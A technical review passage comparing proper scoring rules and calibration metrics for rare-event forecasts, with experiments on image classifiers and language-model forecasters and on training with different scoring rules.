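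### Jewson's case against the Brier score

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argued that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score because it picks the wrong forecast in cases like that of A and B. In his main example, an event happens one time in ten. One forecaster always gives it a probability of 0 and another always says 1/4. The forecast of 0 has the better expected Brier score, with an excess of 0.01 against 0.0225 for the forecast of 1/4. Jewson calls the forecast of 0 "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens fairly often, whereas 1/4 is only somewhat too high. The forecast of 0 also scores better when the true probability is 1/1000 and the other forecast is 1/400.

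Jewson thinks that people judge small probabilities by ratios, and that a score should do the same. He recommends the likelihood, which is the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole series of outcomes. It ranks forecasters in the same order as log loss. He acknowledges that his argument rests on intuition, not proof. The intuition is strong when a forecast is exactly zero, but it is less obvious that 2.5% is a better forecast than 0.1% when the truth is 1%.

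One way to compare forecasts is to see which leads to better decisions. Jewson sets aside users who know in advance what they will use a forecast for, because they can make this comparison directly. In the flood example, suppose a precaution costs $10,000 a year and prevents all flood damage. If an unprotected flood would cost $2 million, the precaution is worth buying when the chance of a flood is above 10,000/2,000,000, or 0.5%. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) uses an equivalent rule to test models on credit card complaints. The rule escalates a complaint when the forecast exceeds a threshold c, with a penalty of c for each unneeded escalation and 1 − c for each missed case.

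The next table gives the expected cost over 1,000 years, with ten floods, for someone who follows each model.

| Damage from an unprotected flood | Threshold for acting | Cost following A | Cost following B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.5% | $20 million | $10 million |
| $500,000 | 2% | $5 million | $10 million |
| $200,000 | 5% | $2 million | $2 million |

In the first row, B's user buys the precaution every year and A's user never does, so A's user pays twice as much. Jewson's argument fits this kind of case. In the second row, B's user still buys the precaution every year, but it costs more than the damage it prevents. A is the better guide here even though missing a flood costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, so a miss being much worse than a false alarm is not enough to favor B. B leads to better decisions only if a miss costs between 99 and 999 times as much. A does better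 if the ratio is between 39 and 99, and outside both ranges the two models lead to the same decision.

When users don't know the costs in advance, choosing a scoring rule amounts to guessing which thresholds will matter. Log loss is the better choice for catastrophes because it puts heavy weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Cheap precautions can prevent enormous losses in these cases, and many decisions depend on whether a risk is above or below a fraction of a percent. This supports Jewson's preference for log loss when forecasting catastrophes, but not his conclusion that everyone should give up the Brier score.

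### Forecasts of zero and clipping

Log loss has the opposite weakness, because a single forecast of zero for an event that then happens makes a model's average loss infinite. Organizers can avoid this by clipping forecasts away from zero. *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal* (Lawson, 2025), a withdrawn plan to add probabilities to an American weather-forecasting contest, would let players put all 100 of their "confidence credits" on one outcome, but software would bound the probabilities to keep the scores finite.

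The clipping limit can determine which model scores best. Here are the expected excess log losses for A, B and a third model, C, which always forecasts zero.

| Lower limit | A (0.1%) | B (2.5%) | C (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0060 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0141 | 0.0060 | 0.0141 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0141 | 0.0060 | 0.0362 |
| none | 0.0141 | 0.0060 | infinite |

With a limit of 0.01, the scorer replaces A's 0.1% and C's zero with 1%, which happens to be the true probability. Both models then get the best possible expected score and beat B. With the same forecasts, a limit of 0.001 puts B first. Clipping also stops log loss from being strictly proper, because every forecast below the limit gets the same score. A benchmark with questions about one-in-a-thousand risks therefore needs a limit well below 0.001, and its organizers should choose and publish the limit before they see any scores.

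Mistakes in recording outcomes cause a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues show that forecasters can then improve their log score by keeping their answers away from 0 and 1. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1% and organizers record the wrong outcome for 1% of questions. They will then record "yes" about 1.1% of the time, so every proper score favors a forecast of 1.1%, eleven times the true probability. Compared with that forecast, a forecast of 0.1% has an expected loss that is 0.016 higher under log loss but only 0.0001 higher under the Brier score. This error rate is realistic, as Paleka and colleagues cite a rate of 1–5% in earlier work that used an AI search tool to resolve questions.

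### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only by the disasters that happened. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts this way rewards alarmism, because always predicting a disaster becomes a good strategy.

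Suppose someone scores the models in the flood example only on the years with a flood. A's Brier score is 0.998 and B's is 0.951. A perfect forecaster, who forecast 1%, gets 0.980, which is worse than B's score. A model that forecast 100% every year gets a perfect score. Log loss and the spherical score rank them in the same order.

Giving disasters extra weight, instead of ignoring the other years, has a milder version of the same effect. If each flood counts K times as much as a year without one, the report with the best expected score is

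Kq / (Kq + 1 − q)

under any proper scoring rule. With q = 0.01 and K = 100, the best report is about 50%. The weight depends on the outcome, so it changes which forecast is optimal, and the score is no longer proper.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the dilemma with 10,000 simulated observations of a numerical quantity. One forecaster made perfect use of a signal about each observation. An "extremist" saw the same signal but always predicted values that were much too high. The researchers scored both with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score to the event that the quantity falls below z and integrates over every value of z. Over all the observations, the perfect forecaster scored 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, where lower is better. On the highest 5% of observations, the extremist scored 0.79 and the perfect forecaster 0.96. The extremist's log score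 on those observations was also better. The reversal disappeared when the signal was strong enough to make the quantity easy to predict, so the dilemma is worst for events such as earthquakes and recessions, which nobody can predict well.

A similar reversal occurred in forecasts of American economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time had the best CRPS and log score over the whole period. But a simpler model with fixed parameters had better scores than that model on both measures in the quarters with the lowest growth, which were about a tenth of the total.

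Selecting questions by the forecast doesn't cause this problem. An evaluator can fairly ask how often floods happened after a model gave them a probability above 10%, because the selection depends only on forecasts made before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Scores that emphasize rare events

Proper weighted scores can emphasize extremes without rewarding alarmism. The threshold-weighted CRPS, for example, gives more weight to high values of z, whatever the outcome. Ordinary observations still count, so a false alarm worsens the score. When Lerch and colleagues put all the weight on values above the 95th percentile, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, which restored the correct order. For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent is a proper rule with most of its weight on low thresholds. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*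 (2021) offers a similar remedy for single-number forecasts.

Weighted scores do not make up for a shortage of extreme events. If no observation falls in the weighted region, the forecaster who gave that region the lowest probability gets the best score, even if that probability was far too low. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was superior. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that they are useful when only one region matters, because they can identify a forecast that is good there and poor elsewhere. A good weighted score doesn't establish calibration. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that a model trained on such a score may still be miscalibrated for extreme events, because better resolution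 can improve the score even as calibration gets worse.

Some AI safety research needs estimates of far smaller probabilities. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) on random inputs. The true probabilities, which they measured by running each model about four billion times per type of input, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Squared error is almost useless on this scale because it hardly distinguishes a good estimate from one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand. They used the Itakura–Saito loss instead,

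q/p − ln(q/p) − 1,

where q is the true probability and p the estimate. It is proper and depends only on the ratio q/p, so an error by a given factor costs the same however rare the event is. It also penalizes underestimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.70, and one ten times too high costs 1.40. In the flood example, A's loss is 6.70 and B's is 0.32, a much wider gap than under log loss.

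This loss works best when the evaluator knows the true probability. It can be rewritten for single outcomes, as 1/p + ln p if the event happens and ln p if it does not, where p is the forecast. But a forecast close to zero then earns an almost unlimited reward each time the event does not happen. The loss is also infinite for an estimate of zero, which several of the methods often returned, so Wu and Hilton fitted a correction to each method's estimates before scoring them.

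Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this correction requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They propose a proper loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. Using the same models and tokens, they compared their estimation method with an older one from Wu and Hilton that tends to overestimate. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates by the same factor about equally, the new method scored better on two of the three language models and roughly tied on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, the older method scored better. The older method also scored better under the Itakura–Saito loss, so the reversal did not depend on the new loss. Parulekar and Liu conclude that someone auditing for catastrophic failures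 may prefer the method that overestimates, while someone avoiding false alarms may prefer the other.

### Question sets with few events

The calculations for A and B assume we know the true probability and can average over an unlimited number of questions. On a real question set, chance has a large effect. The next table shows what could happen over 100 independent years at the flood site.

| Floods in 100 years | Probability | Better by Brier and spherical score | Better by log loss |
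|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | A | A |
| 1 | 37% | A | B |
| 2 or more | 26% | B | B |

Log loss favors B in expectation but has a 37% chance of ranking A first, while the Brier score favors A in expectation but has a 26% chance of ranking B first. Separating the two models reliably would take several thousand such forecasts. Chance matters in Jewson's example too, because his 1-in-1,000 event has a 90% chance of never happening in 100 trials. If it never happens, a forecast of 0 has a perfect likelihood. Jewson overlooks this when he writes that the likelihood favors a forecast of 1/4 over a forecast of 0 in every sample.

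Expected scores therefore show which kind of error a rule penalizes more, but we can't use them to determine which of two models is better on a set with one or two events. We don't know the true probabilities, and a single extra event can change which model ranks higher.

Simulations avoid this difficulty. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on events in Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. The models read a report on a city and gave probabilities for events over the next three to ten game years. The researchers then replayed each city 1,000 times from the same point and used the share of replays in which an event happened as its true probability, so they could measure the error in each forecast directly. They selected 940 rare-event questions, with true probabilities above zero and no higher than 5%, and scored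 the forecasts by excess log loss in bits (log base 2).

The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. For a single event with a probability of 1.5%, forecasting 5% instead of 1.5% increases the expected log loss by 0.025 bits, and forecasting 30% increases it by 0.42 bits. No model beat a constant forecast of 5%, although that constant was chosen with knowledge of the range of probabilities in the set. Sixteen of the 24 models beat a base rate calculated from other cities. More capable models tended to overestimate less.

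These results may exaggerate how miscalibrated the models are. The models received only a written report, while the replays started from the full state of the game. Suppose the same report fits two cities equally well, one with a 1% risk of disaster and one with a 9% risk. The best forecast from the report is 5% for both, and it is perfectly calibrated. But a set of questions restricted to true risks of 5% or less includes only the first city, where 5% is five times too high. Selecting questions by their true probability avoids the forecaster's dilemma, but it makes some overestimation inevitable for models with incomplete information.

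It also favors models that forecast low probabilities in general. On 300 rare-event questions from FreeCiv, a strategy game, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%, while the average true probability was 2%. The nine models that beat the base rate had the lowest forecasts overall, which hurt their scores on questions about more likely events.

Rare outcomes also matter in forecasts of quantities, where the choice of score can reverse the apparent effect of capability. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compares models' forecasts in FreeCiv with their scores on an index of general capability. At the longest horizon, more capable models did better by Brier score on yes-or-no questions (a rank correlation of 0.45) but worse by CRPS on questions about amounts (−0.42). The reversal remained when the researchers calculated Brier scores from the same numerical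 forecasts. The more capable models extended rapid growth too far, and when the growth stopped, their highest estimates were very far off. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question about a single threshold can't exceed 1, whereas CRPS keeps increasing with the size of the error. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of score.

The later ForecastBench-Sim paper found that upper estimates were more often too low. In historical measles data, case counts exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time at 20 weeks, compared with at most 25% for a calibrated forecaster. Both findings can be true if most forecasts were too low and a minority were far too high, because the 82% figure counts misses, while CRPS also reflects their size.

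There is less evidence about human experts. Lee and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have not yet been able to assess people's accuracy on low-probability questions about long-run risks. Most of those questions have not resolved, and a catastrophe that happens at most once would provide little evidence of whether 0.1% or 2.5% was the better forecast.

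## Experiments that apply many calibration metrics to the same models

In a second example with Alice and Bob, Yang and colleagues imagine two events with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Alice forecasts 1 and 0, and Bob forecasts 0.5 for both. Over many such pairs of events, they would get these scores.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
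| Bob | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each of Alice's forecasts differs from the observed frequency by 0.1, so her ECE is 0.1. Bob always states the base rate, which gives any forecaster an ECE of zero. Alice does much better than Bob on the Brier score, but she ranks last on log loss because she gives zero probability to things that happen a tenth of the time. If she said 0.99 and 0.01 instead, she would beat Bob on log loss too (0.470 against 0.693), but her ECE would still be worse than his.

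Bob does better on ECE because ECE is not a proper score. Suppose a forecaster replaces all its forecasts with their average. They then fall into one group, so the ECE is the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. This gap can't be larger than the old ECE, because forecasts that were too high now offset forecasts that were too low. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that, whatever the outcomes, averaging never worsens ECE or several related measures, including some that don't use bins.

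Suppose four events have true probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, and only the last two happen. An honest forecaster who states those probabilities has an ECE of 0.425 if each forecast gets its own bin, while one who says 0.5 every time has an ECE of zero.

Theorists call a calibration measure truthful if an honest forecaster always gets close to the lowest expected error anyone could achieve. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) found no existing measure that is truthful and also gives accurate forecasts a low error and bad forecasts a high one. For some measures, a dishonest forecaster's total error barely grows with the number of events, while an honest forecaster's grows at least as fast as the square root of that number.

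*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes a measure that does reward honesty, the subsampled smooth calibration error. The ordinary smooth version multiplies each difference between outcome and forecast by a weight that changes gradually with the forecast, and picks the weights that maximize the total. The subsampled version does this on a random subset of the events. But truthfulness in this sense doesn't solve the problem of Alice and Bob, because it requires only that honest forecasters come close to the best possible value, and a forecaster who repeats the base rate may come close too.

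In *Calibeating* (2023), Foster and Hart argue that calibration alone is the wrong test of expertise, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run by following a randomized procedure, as Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998. Foster and Hart also give a simple way to correct someone else's forecasts as they arrive. If it rained on 40% of the past days on which a forecaster said 70%, the next 70% is replaced with 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's calibration error, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. Since anyone can make this correction, Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score, although they still consider calibration useful.

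Yang and colleagues defend calibration error with a betting example. An event happens half the time, and a contract on either outcome costs 50 cents. One forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is wrong, say, 2% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.02. Another says 2/3 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, and is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.167. A bettor who values money on a logarithmic scale and trusts the first forecaster stakes everything each time and eventually loses it all. The same bettor does well with the second forecaster. This is a good argument against relying on the Brier score when ruin is possible, but a weak one for ECE, because log loss also ranks the second forecaster first. Bob's constant 0.5 would also be perfectly calibrated in this market, but someone who bet on it would never make any money.

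### Choices inside a calibration metric

A published ECE also depends on settings that its readers rarely see, of which the number of bins is the most familiar. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, give an extreme example with 1,000 answers. A classifier states a confidence of 0.52 on 450 of them and gets them all wrong, and states 0.58 on the other 550 and gets them all right. With ten equal bins, all the answers fall between 0.5 and 0.6, so overconfidence on the first group cancels underconfidence on the second. The average confidence is 0.553, the accuracy is 0.550, and the ECE is 0.003, which looks almost perfect. With 20 bins, the two groups separate and the ECE rises to 0.465.

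The spacing of the bins matters too. Image classifiers give most of their answers with confidence close to 1, so if all bins have the same width, one or two hold nearly all the answers. Nixon and colleagues describe an alternative, adaptive binning, which puts the same number of answers in each bin. This gives a finer picture where most of the answers are, but they acknowledge that the bins can become very wide where answers are sparse.

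On questions with three or more possible answers, the evaluator has to decide which probabilities to check. Standard ECE checks only the top answer's probability. Suppose a model repeatedly gives 60% to disease A, 30% to B and 10% to C, and 60% of the patients have A, 10% have B and 30% have C. The model is perfectly calibrated for its top answer, but it badly underrates C. Lane distinguishes two stricter standards. Class-wise calibration requires each class's probabilities to be right on their own, and full multiclass calibration requires the whole list to be right at once.

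Pooling the classes can also hide errors. Suppose a model predicts "cat" 100 times and "dog" 100 times, always with 80% confidence, and 70 of the cat predictions and 90 of the dog predictions are right. Its pooled error is zero, but each class has a gap of 0.10 when measured separately. Metrics also differ in whether they average absolute or squared gaps, which can reverse a ranking, as we saw earlier, and in whether they ignore tiny probabilities. With 1,000 classes, nearly all the predicted probabilities are close to zero, and they can outweigh the rest if they are included.

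### Nixon and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers

Nixon and colleagues built 32 metrics by trying every combination of five of these settings, each with two options: bin spacing, top answer or all answers, per class or pooled, absolute or squared gaps, and whether to drop probabilities below 0.01. They used the metrics to rank eight recalibration methods, which adjust a trained model's probabilities without retraining it. They applied all eight methods to the same neural network and the same data, CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

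Six of the eight methods came first under at least one metric, including the two shown in the table. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes the model more or less confident overall. Class-conditional histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed for similar forecasts of the same class on a separate set of images.

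| Metric | Best method | Place of temperature scaling | Place of class-conditional histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ECE | Temperature scaling | 1st | 6th |
| ECE with adaptive bins | Bootstrap histogram binning | 5th | 6th |
| ECE over all answers | Temperature scaling tuned to ECE | 2nd | 4th |
| ECE per class | Class-conditional histogram binning | 3rd | 1st |
| ECE per class, squared gaps | Neural network scaling | 3rd | 8th |

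Squaring the gaps was enough to move class-conditional histogram binning from first place to last. However, these ranks come from one network on one dataset. They also don't show how far apart the methods were, so some of the changes in rank may reflect differences too small to matter.

A separate comparison gives the actual errors. It sets plain histogram binning, which pools the classes, against the class-conditional version.

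| Data | Metric | No recalibration | Plain histogram binning | Class-conditional histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 0.0245 | 0.0070 | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE per class | 0.0301 | 0.0212 | 0.0189 |
| ImageNet | ECE | 0.0669 | 0.0147 | 0.0831 |
| ImageNet | ECE per class | 0.2237 | 0.1810 | 0.1561 |

The same rank reversal appears on both datasets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the class-conditional version looks worse than doing nothing when measured by ECE, but best when each class is measured separately. Each method scores best on the metric that matches its own procedure. Nixon and colleagues found the same bias when they tuned temperature scaling to different metrics. On ImageNet, the average ECE was 0.021 after tuning to pooled metrics and 0.059 after tuning to per-class ones. A developer who has tuned a model to a benchmark's exact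 metric therefore has an advantage that is weak evidence of better calibration in general.

They also trained ten models with the same architecture on each of three image datasets and checked whether the metrics ranked them alike. Depending on the settings, the average rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.62 on CIFAR-10, 0.17 and 0.29 on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.11 and 0.35 on MNIST. Bickel's correlations between proper scores on exams were much higher, above 0.99. Neural networks classify MNIST's handwritten digits almost perfectly, so part of the disagreement there is probably noise among models with very small errors.

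The paper's formula for rank correlation mistakenly adds up the absolute differences in rank instead of their squares. This is probably only a misprint, since with ten models the printed formula can't give a value below about 0.70 and so can't have produced these results.

Changing only the number of bins, from 10 to 50 in steps of 10, also reordered the recalibration methods. The average rank correlation across bin counts was 0.59 for metrics with adaptive bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins, so Nixon and colleagues recommend adaptive bins. They also recommend squaring the gaps, but the evidence for this is weaker. Metrics with squared gaps agreed with each other more than those with absolute gaps did on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but less on MNIST. They were also more sensitive to the number of bins, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for absolute gaps.

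These experiments show that changing a metric's settings can change how models rank even when the forecasts stay the same, but they can't show which settings matter to a user. A doctor who must rule out the second most likely disease needs a metric that covers every answer, while someone who acts only on the top answer does not. Agreement between metrics doesn't show which settings matter either, since two metrics can agree because they share a flaw.

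### Tests against a known calibration error

Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real classifier, so Nixon and colleagues couldn't check which ranking was right. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, got around this by simulating outcomes. They started with the real predictions of eight classifiers on each of 43 datasets, 22 with two possible outcomes and 21 with more. For each classifier, they trained another model to estimate how often each outcome follows a given forecast. They treated those estimates as the truth and drew new outcomes from them at random, which let them calculate every classifier's true calibration error exactly.

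Their own method, V-ECE, uses no bins. It trains a recalibrator on four fifths of the data and applies it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth has been held out once. For yes-or-no events and absolute gaps, only the direction of the recalibrator's correction matters. If the recalibrator lowers a forecast, V-ECE counts the forecast minus the outcome, and if it raises the forecast, V-ECE counts the outcome minus the forecast. Suppose a model says 0.8 about events that happen 70% of the time. If the recalibrator correctly lowers these forecasts, the average count is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, the true gap. Raising them would give −0.1, so on average a poor recalibrator makes the estimate too low, never too high.

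The next table shows how well several estimators recovered the true order of the eight models, using absolute gaps. A random guess would pick the best-calibrated model 12.5% of the time.

| Outcomes | Estimator | Rank correlation with true order | Found the best-calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0.79 | 59% |
| Two | ECE, 15 adaptive bins | 0.71 | 41% |
| Two | V-ECE | 0.66 | 32% |
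| Three or more | V-ECE | 0.89 | 57% |
| Three or more | Kernel-based ECE | 0.73 | 43% |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives lower correlations, such as 0.82 instead of 0.89 for V-ECE, but the results in both favor V-ECE for three or more outcomes and other estimators for two outcomes.

With two outcomes, traditional ECE ordered the models better than V-ECE did, although it was less accurate. It overestimated the true error in 88% of trials, typically by about a third, whereas V-ECE was typically 16% too low. An overestimate that affects all eight models alike doesn't change their order. Ranking systems may therefore require a different estimator from measuring a single system's error. The result also weakens the case for adaptive bins, which did slightly worse here than equal-width ones, though the difference is about the size of the statistical uncertainty.

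Even the best estimator in the table failed to identify the best-calibrated model about two times in five. This may be a hard test, because many of the two-outcome classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012. The true values also came from a fitted model that may be rougher than reality, and all the data were tabular. For three or more outcomes, Berta and colleagues checked the full list of probabilities, which ordinary bins can't handle, so we can't tell from these results how V-ECE compares with the usual top-answer ECE.

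Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, avoid bins in a different way. Their measure, rankECE, sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, multiplies each forecast's error (the outcome minus the forecast) by the error of the next forecast in the list, and averages the products. Neighboring forecasts are almost equal, so their calibration gaps should be too. The random noise in one outcome is independent of the noise in the next, so it averages out and leaves the square of the gap.

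For the classifier with 450 wrong answers at 0.52 and 550 right ones at 0.58, the true average squared gap is 0.219. Multiplying neighbors gives 0.218, and ten equal bins give 0.00001. This assumes that the forecasts within each group differ very slightly, so there are no ties.

Chatterjee and Barber compared rankECE with squared-gap ECE, which they computed with 10 bins and with three bin counts that grow with the sample size. In simulations, rankECE approached the true value fastest. Using 10 bins missed much of the calibration error when the model's miscalibration changed direction many times between 0 and 1, and using one bin for every 20 forecasts gave estimates that stayed too high. They also tested four language classifiers that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive. Ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers but gave inconsistent results for the other two. Estimation error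 that differs between models can change their ranking.

Chatterjee and Barber didn't test whether rankECE gets the order right, however. RankECE covers only two-outcome forecasts, and for the real reviews the "true" value was a corrected binned estimate from a larger sample. They also argue that rankECE is accurate in practice because real classifiers' errors usually vary smoothly. If so, the rapidly changing patterns on which ten bins did worst should be uncommon. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that no method can be accurate for every possible pattern.

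### Labels that are probabilities

All these metrics compare forecasts with outcomes that either happened or didn't. Some datasets instead use a probability as the label, such as a radiologist's 70% confidence that a tumor is malignant or the share of annotators who called a comment abusive. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes comparing the average forecast in each bin with the average label. When every label is 0 or 1, SMECE equals ECE.

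Leznik compared ECE and SMECE on 5,000 simulated cases, using one model that stated the exact probability of each case and another that was overconfident. Lower scores are better on both metrics. ECE ranked the overconfident model first, with 0.0401 to the exact model's 0.1159, while SMECE gave the exact model a perfect 0 and the overconfident one about 0.076. In the setting with the most uncertainty, ECE ranked pairs of models correctly 40% of the time and SMECE 90%.

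The reversal comes from how Leznik made the yes-or-no labels for ECE. Every case with a probability above one half was labeled "yes", including all the cases that the exact model rated at 0.7. Against these labels, the exact model is underconfident, and ECE correctly measures this. If the labels had been drawn at random according to each case's probability, about 70% of those cases would have been "yes", and Leznik acknowledges that the exact model's ECE would then approach zero as the data grew. The experiment is therefore a warning about rounding labels more than about ECE. The same problem affects any benchmark that turns a 7-to-3 vote among annotators into a "yes".

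SMECE also shares ECE's main weakness. The probabilities in this simulation average one half, so a model that always predicted 0.5 would have a SMECE close to zero as well. The Brier score, which can also use probabilistic labels, would distinguish that model from the exact one.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody seems to have run an experiment as broad as Nixon and colleagues' on language models, but several recent papers vary one or two settings. Language models pose a special difficulty because they tend to state their confidence using a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for its confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and most of the stated confidences clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100. Confidences of 90 and 95 can share a bin when there are ten bins but not when there are 20, and the ECE differed by up to about 13% between the two.

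A 13% change in ECE could reorder models with similar scores. The three best-calibrated models that Yang and colleagues highlight had ECEs of 0.041, 0.042 and 0.043, all calculated with ten bins. For these models, a 13% change would be about 0.005, more than twice the gap between first and third, so using a different number of bins could change their order unless it shifted all three ECEs by similar amounts.

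Larger differences in calibration seem to persist when the binning rule changes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) used five binning rules to compare the original confidences of the model Laya with two recalibrated versions. The original's ECE ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, but it was always the worst of the three, and temperature scaling was always the best. Temperature scaling's lead over the other recalibration method shrank, however, from 0.035 with ten equal-width bins to 0.014 with ten adaptive bins. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that two models were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins.

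That paper also reports a disagreement between ECE and the Brier score. LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese (0.419), but its Brier score there (0.196) was its second best among the non-English languages tested. If both figures describe the same confidences, the model must have got only a few percent of the Chinese questions right. The uncertainty term in the Brier score is then close to zero, so the score can be fairly low even when the calibration error is large. The paper advises against interpreting calibration metrics at all when a model's accuracy is no better than chance.

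*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more useful disagreement between metrics. It compared three ways of measuring a language model's confidence on the same 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. Behavioral consensus, which infers confidence from the models' behavior instead of asking for a number, had a worse ECE than verbal confidence but the best Brier score of the three, at 0.147. By Murphy's formula, its Brier score was best because its calibration error added only 0.008, while its resolution subtracted 0.064, about twice as much as the resolution of verbal confidence. After recalibration, verbal confidence almost never rose above 0.50 and stayed near the base rate, so it had a low ECE for the same reason as Bob.

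Researchers don't agree on the settings either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins, notes that the results depend on this choice, and adds a smoothed version of ECE. It also reports average confidence minus accuracy. This shows whether a model is overconfident overall, but overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others, as if all the answers were in a single bin. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses an algorithm that adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next, so two models in the same study can have different numbers of bins.

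Most developers publish no calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They want every major leaderboard to add a calibration column. This would be an improvement, but if the column contained only ECE, a model could rank first by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time. A Brier score calculated from the same confidences would reveal this. Publishing the confidences would also let readers recalculate ECE with settings that suit their decisions.

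## Training experiments that change only the scoring rule

Developers also use proper scoring rules to train models, so the choice of rule can affect the forecasts themselves as well as how they rank. Turtel and colleagues tested this by training GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, five times and changing only the rule. They used the log, Brier and spherical rules and two from the beta family, Beta(2,8) (weighted toward low thresholds) and Beta(8,8) (weighted toward the middle).

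The questions were about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff. The model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and forecast what would happen after it. Turtel and colleagues used 7,076 questions for training and kept 965 for testing. Of the test questions, 28.5% resolved "yes", so always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204 and a log loss of 0.598 on them.

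### How the reward compares forecasts

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that earn higher rewards. For each training question, the model here wrote eight responses, each ending in a probability. The training method, Dr. GRPO, scores the eight forecasts against the outcome, then subtracts the group's average from each score to get that response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

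The next table shows the advantages in a smaller group of four forecasts. Signs are reversed where necessary so that higher scores are better.

| Forecast | Event happens: Brier | Event happens: log | Does not happen: Brier | Does not happen: log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.268 | −1.727 | +0.052 | +0.195 |
| 0.10 | −0.117 | −0.118 | +0.043 | +0.110 |
| 0.20 | +0.053 | +0.576 | +0.013 | −0.008 |
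| 0.40 | +0.333 | +1.269 | −0.107 | −0.296 |

If the event happens, both rules discourage the two lowest forecasts, but the penalty for 0.02 is about twice the penalty for 0.10 under the Brier score and about 15 times under the log score. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast of 0.20 is slightly better than average under the Brier score and slightly worse under the log score, so training with the Brier score makes that forecast more likely, while training with the log score makes it less likely.

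All strictly proper rules have the same best answer, but these differences matter because training stops long before the model knows every true probability. Turtel and colleagues trained for 200 steps with a batch size of 32. If each batch held 32 questions, that is less than one pass through the training set. The model also uses the same weights for every question, so a change that improves its forecasts of unlikely events may make others worse. The scoring rule determines whether such a change increases the reward.

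Subtracting the average doesn't change which forecast is best, but dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the original version of GRPO also does, changes it. In the table, the log rewards vary six times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing removes this difference, so the less likely outcome counts for too little. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the resulting bias in large groups. If a model's forecasts were spread like the four above and the event's true probability were 20%, training would push the model toward a forecast of about 4%.

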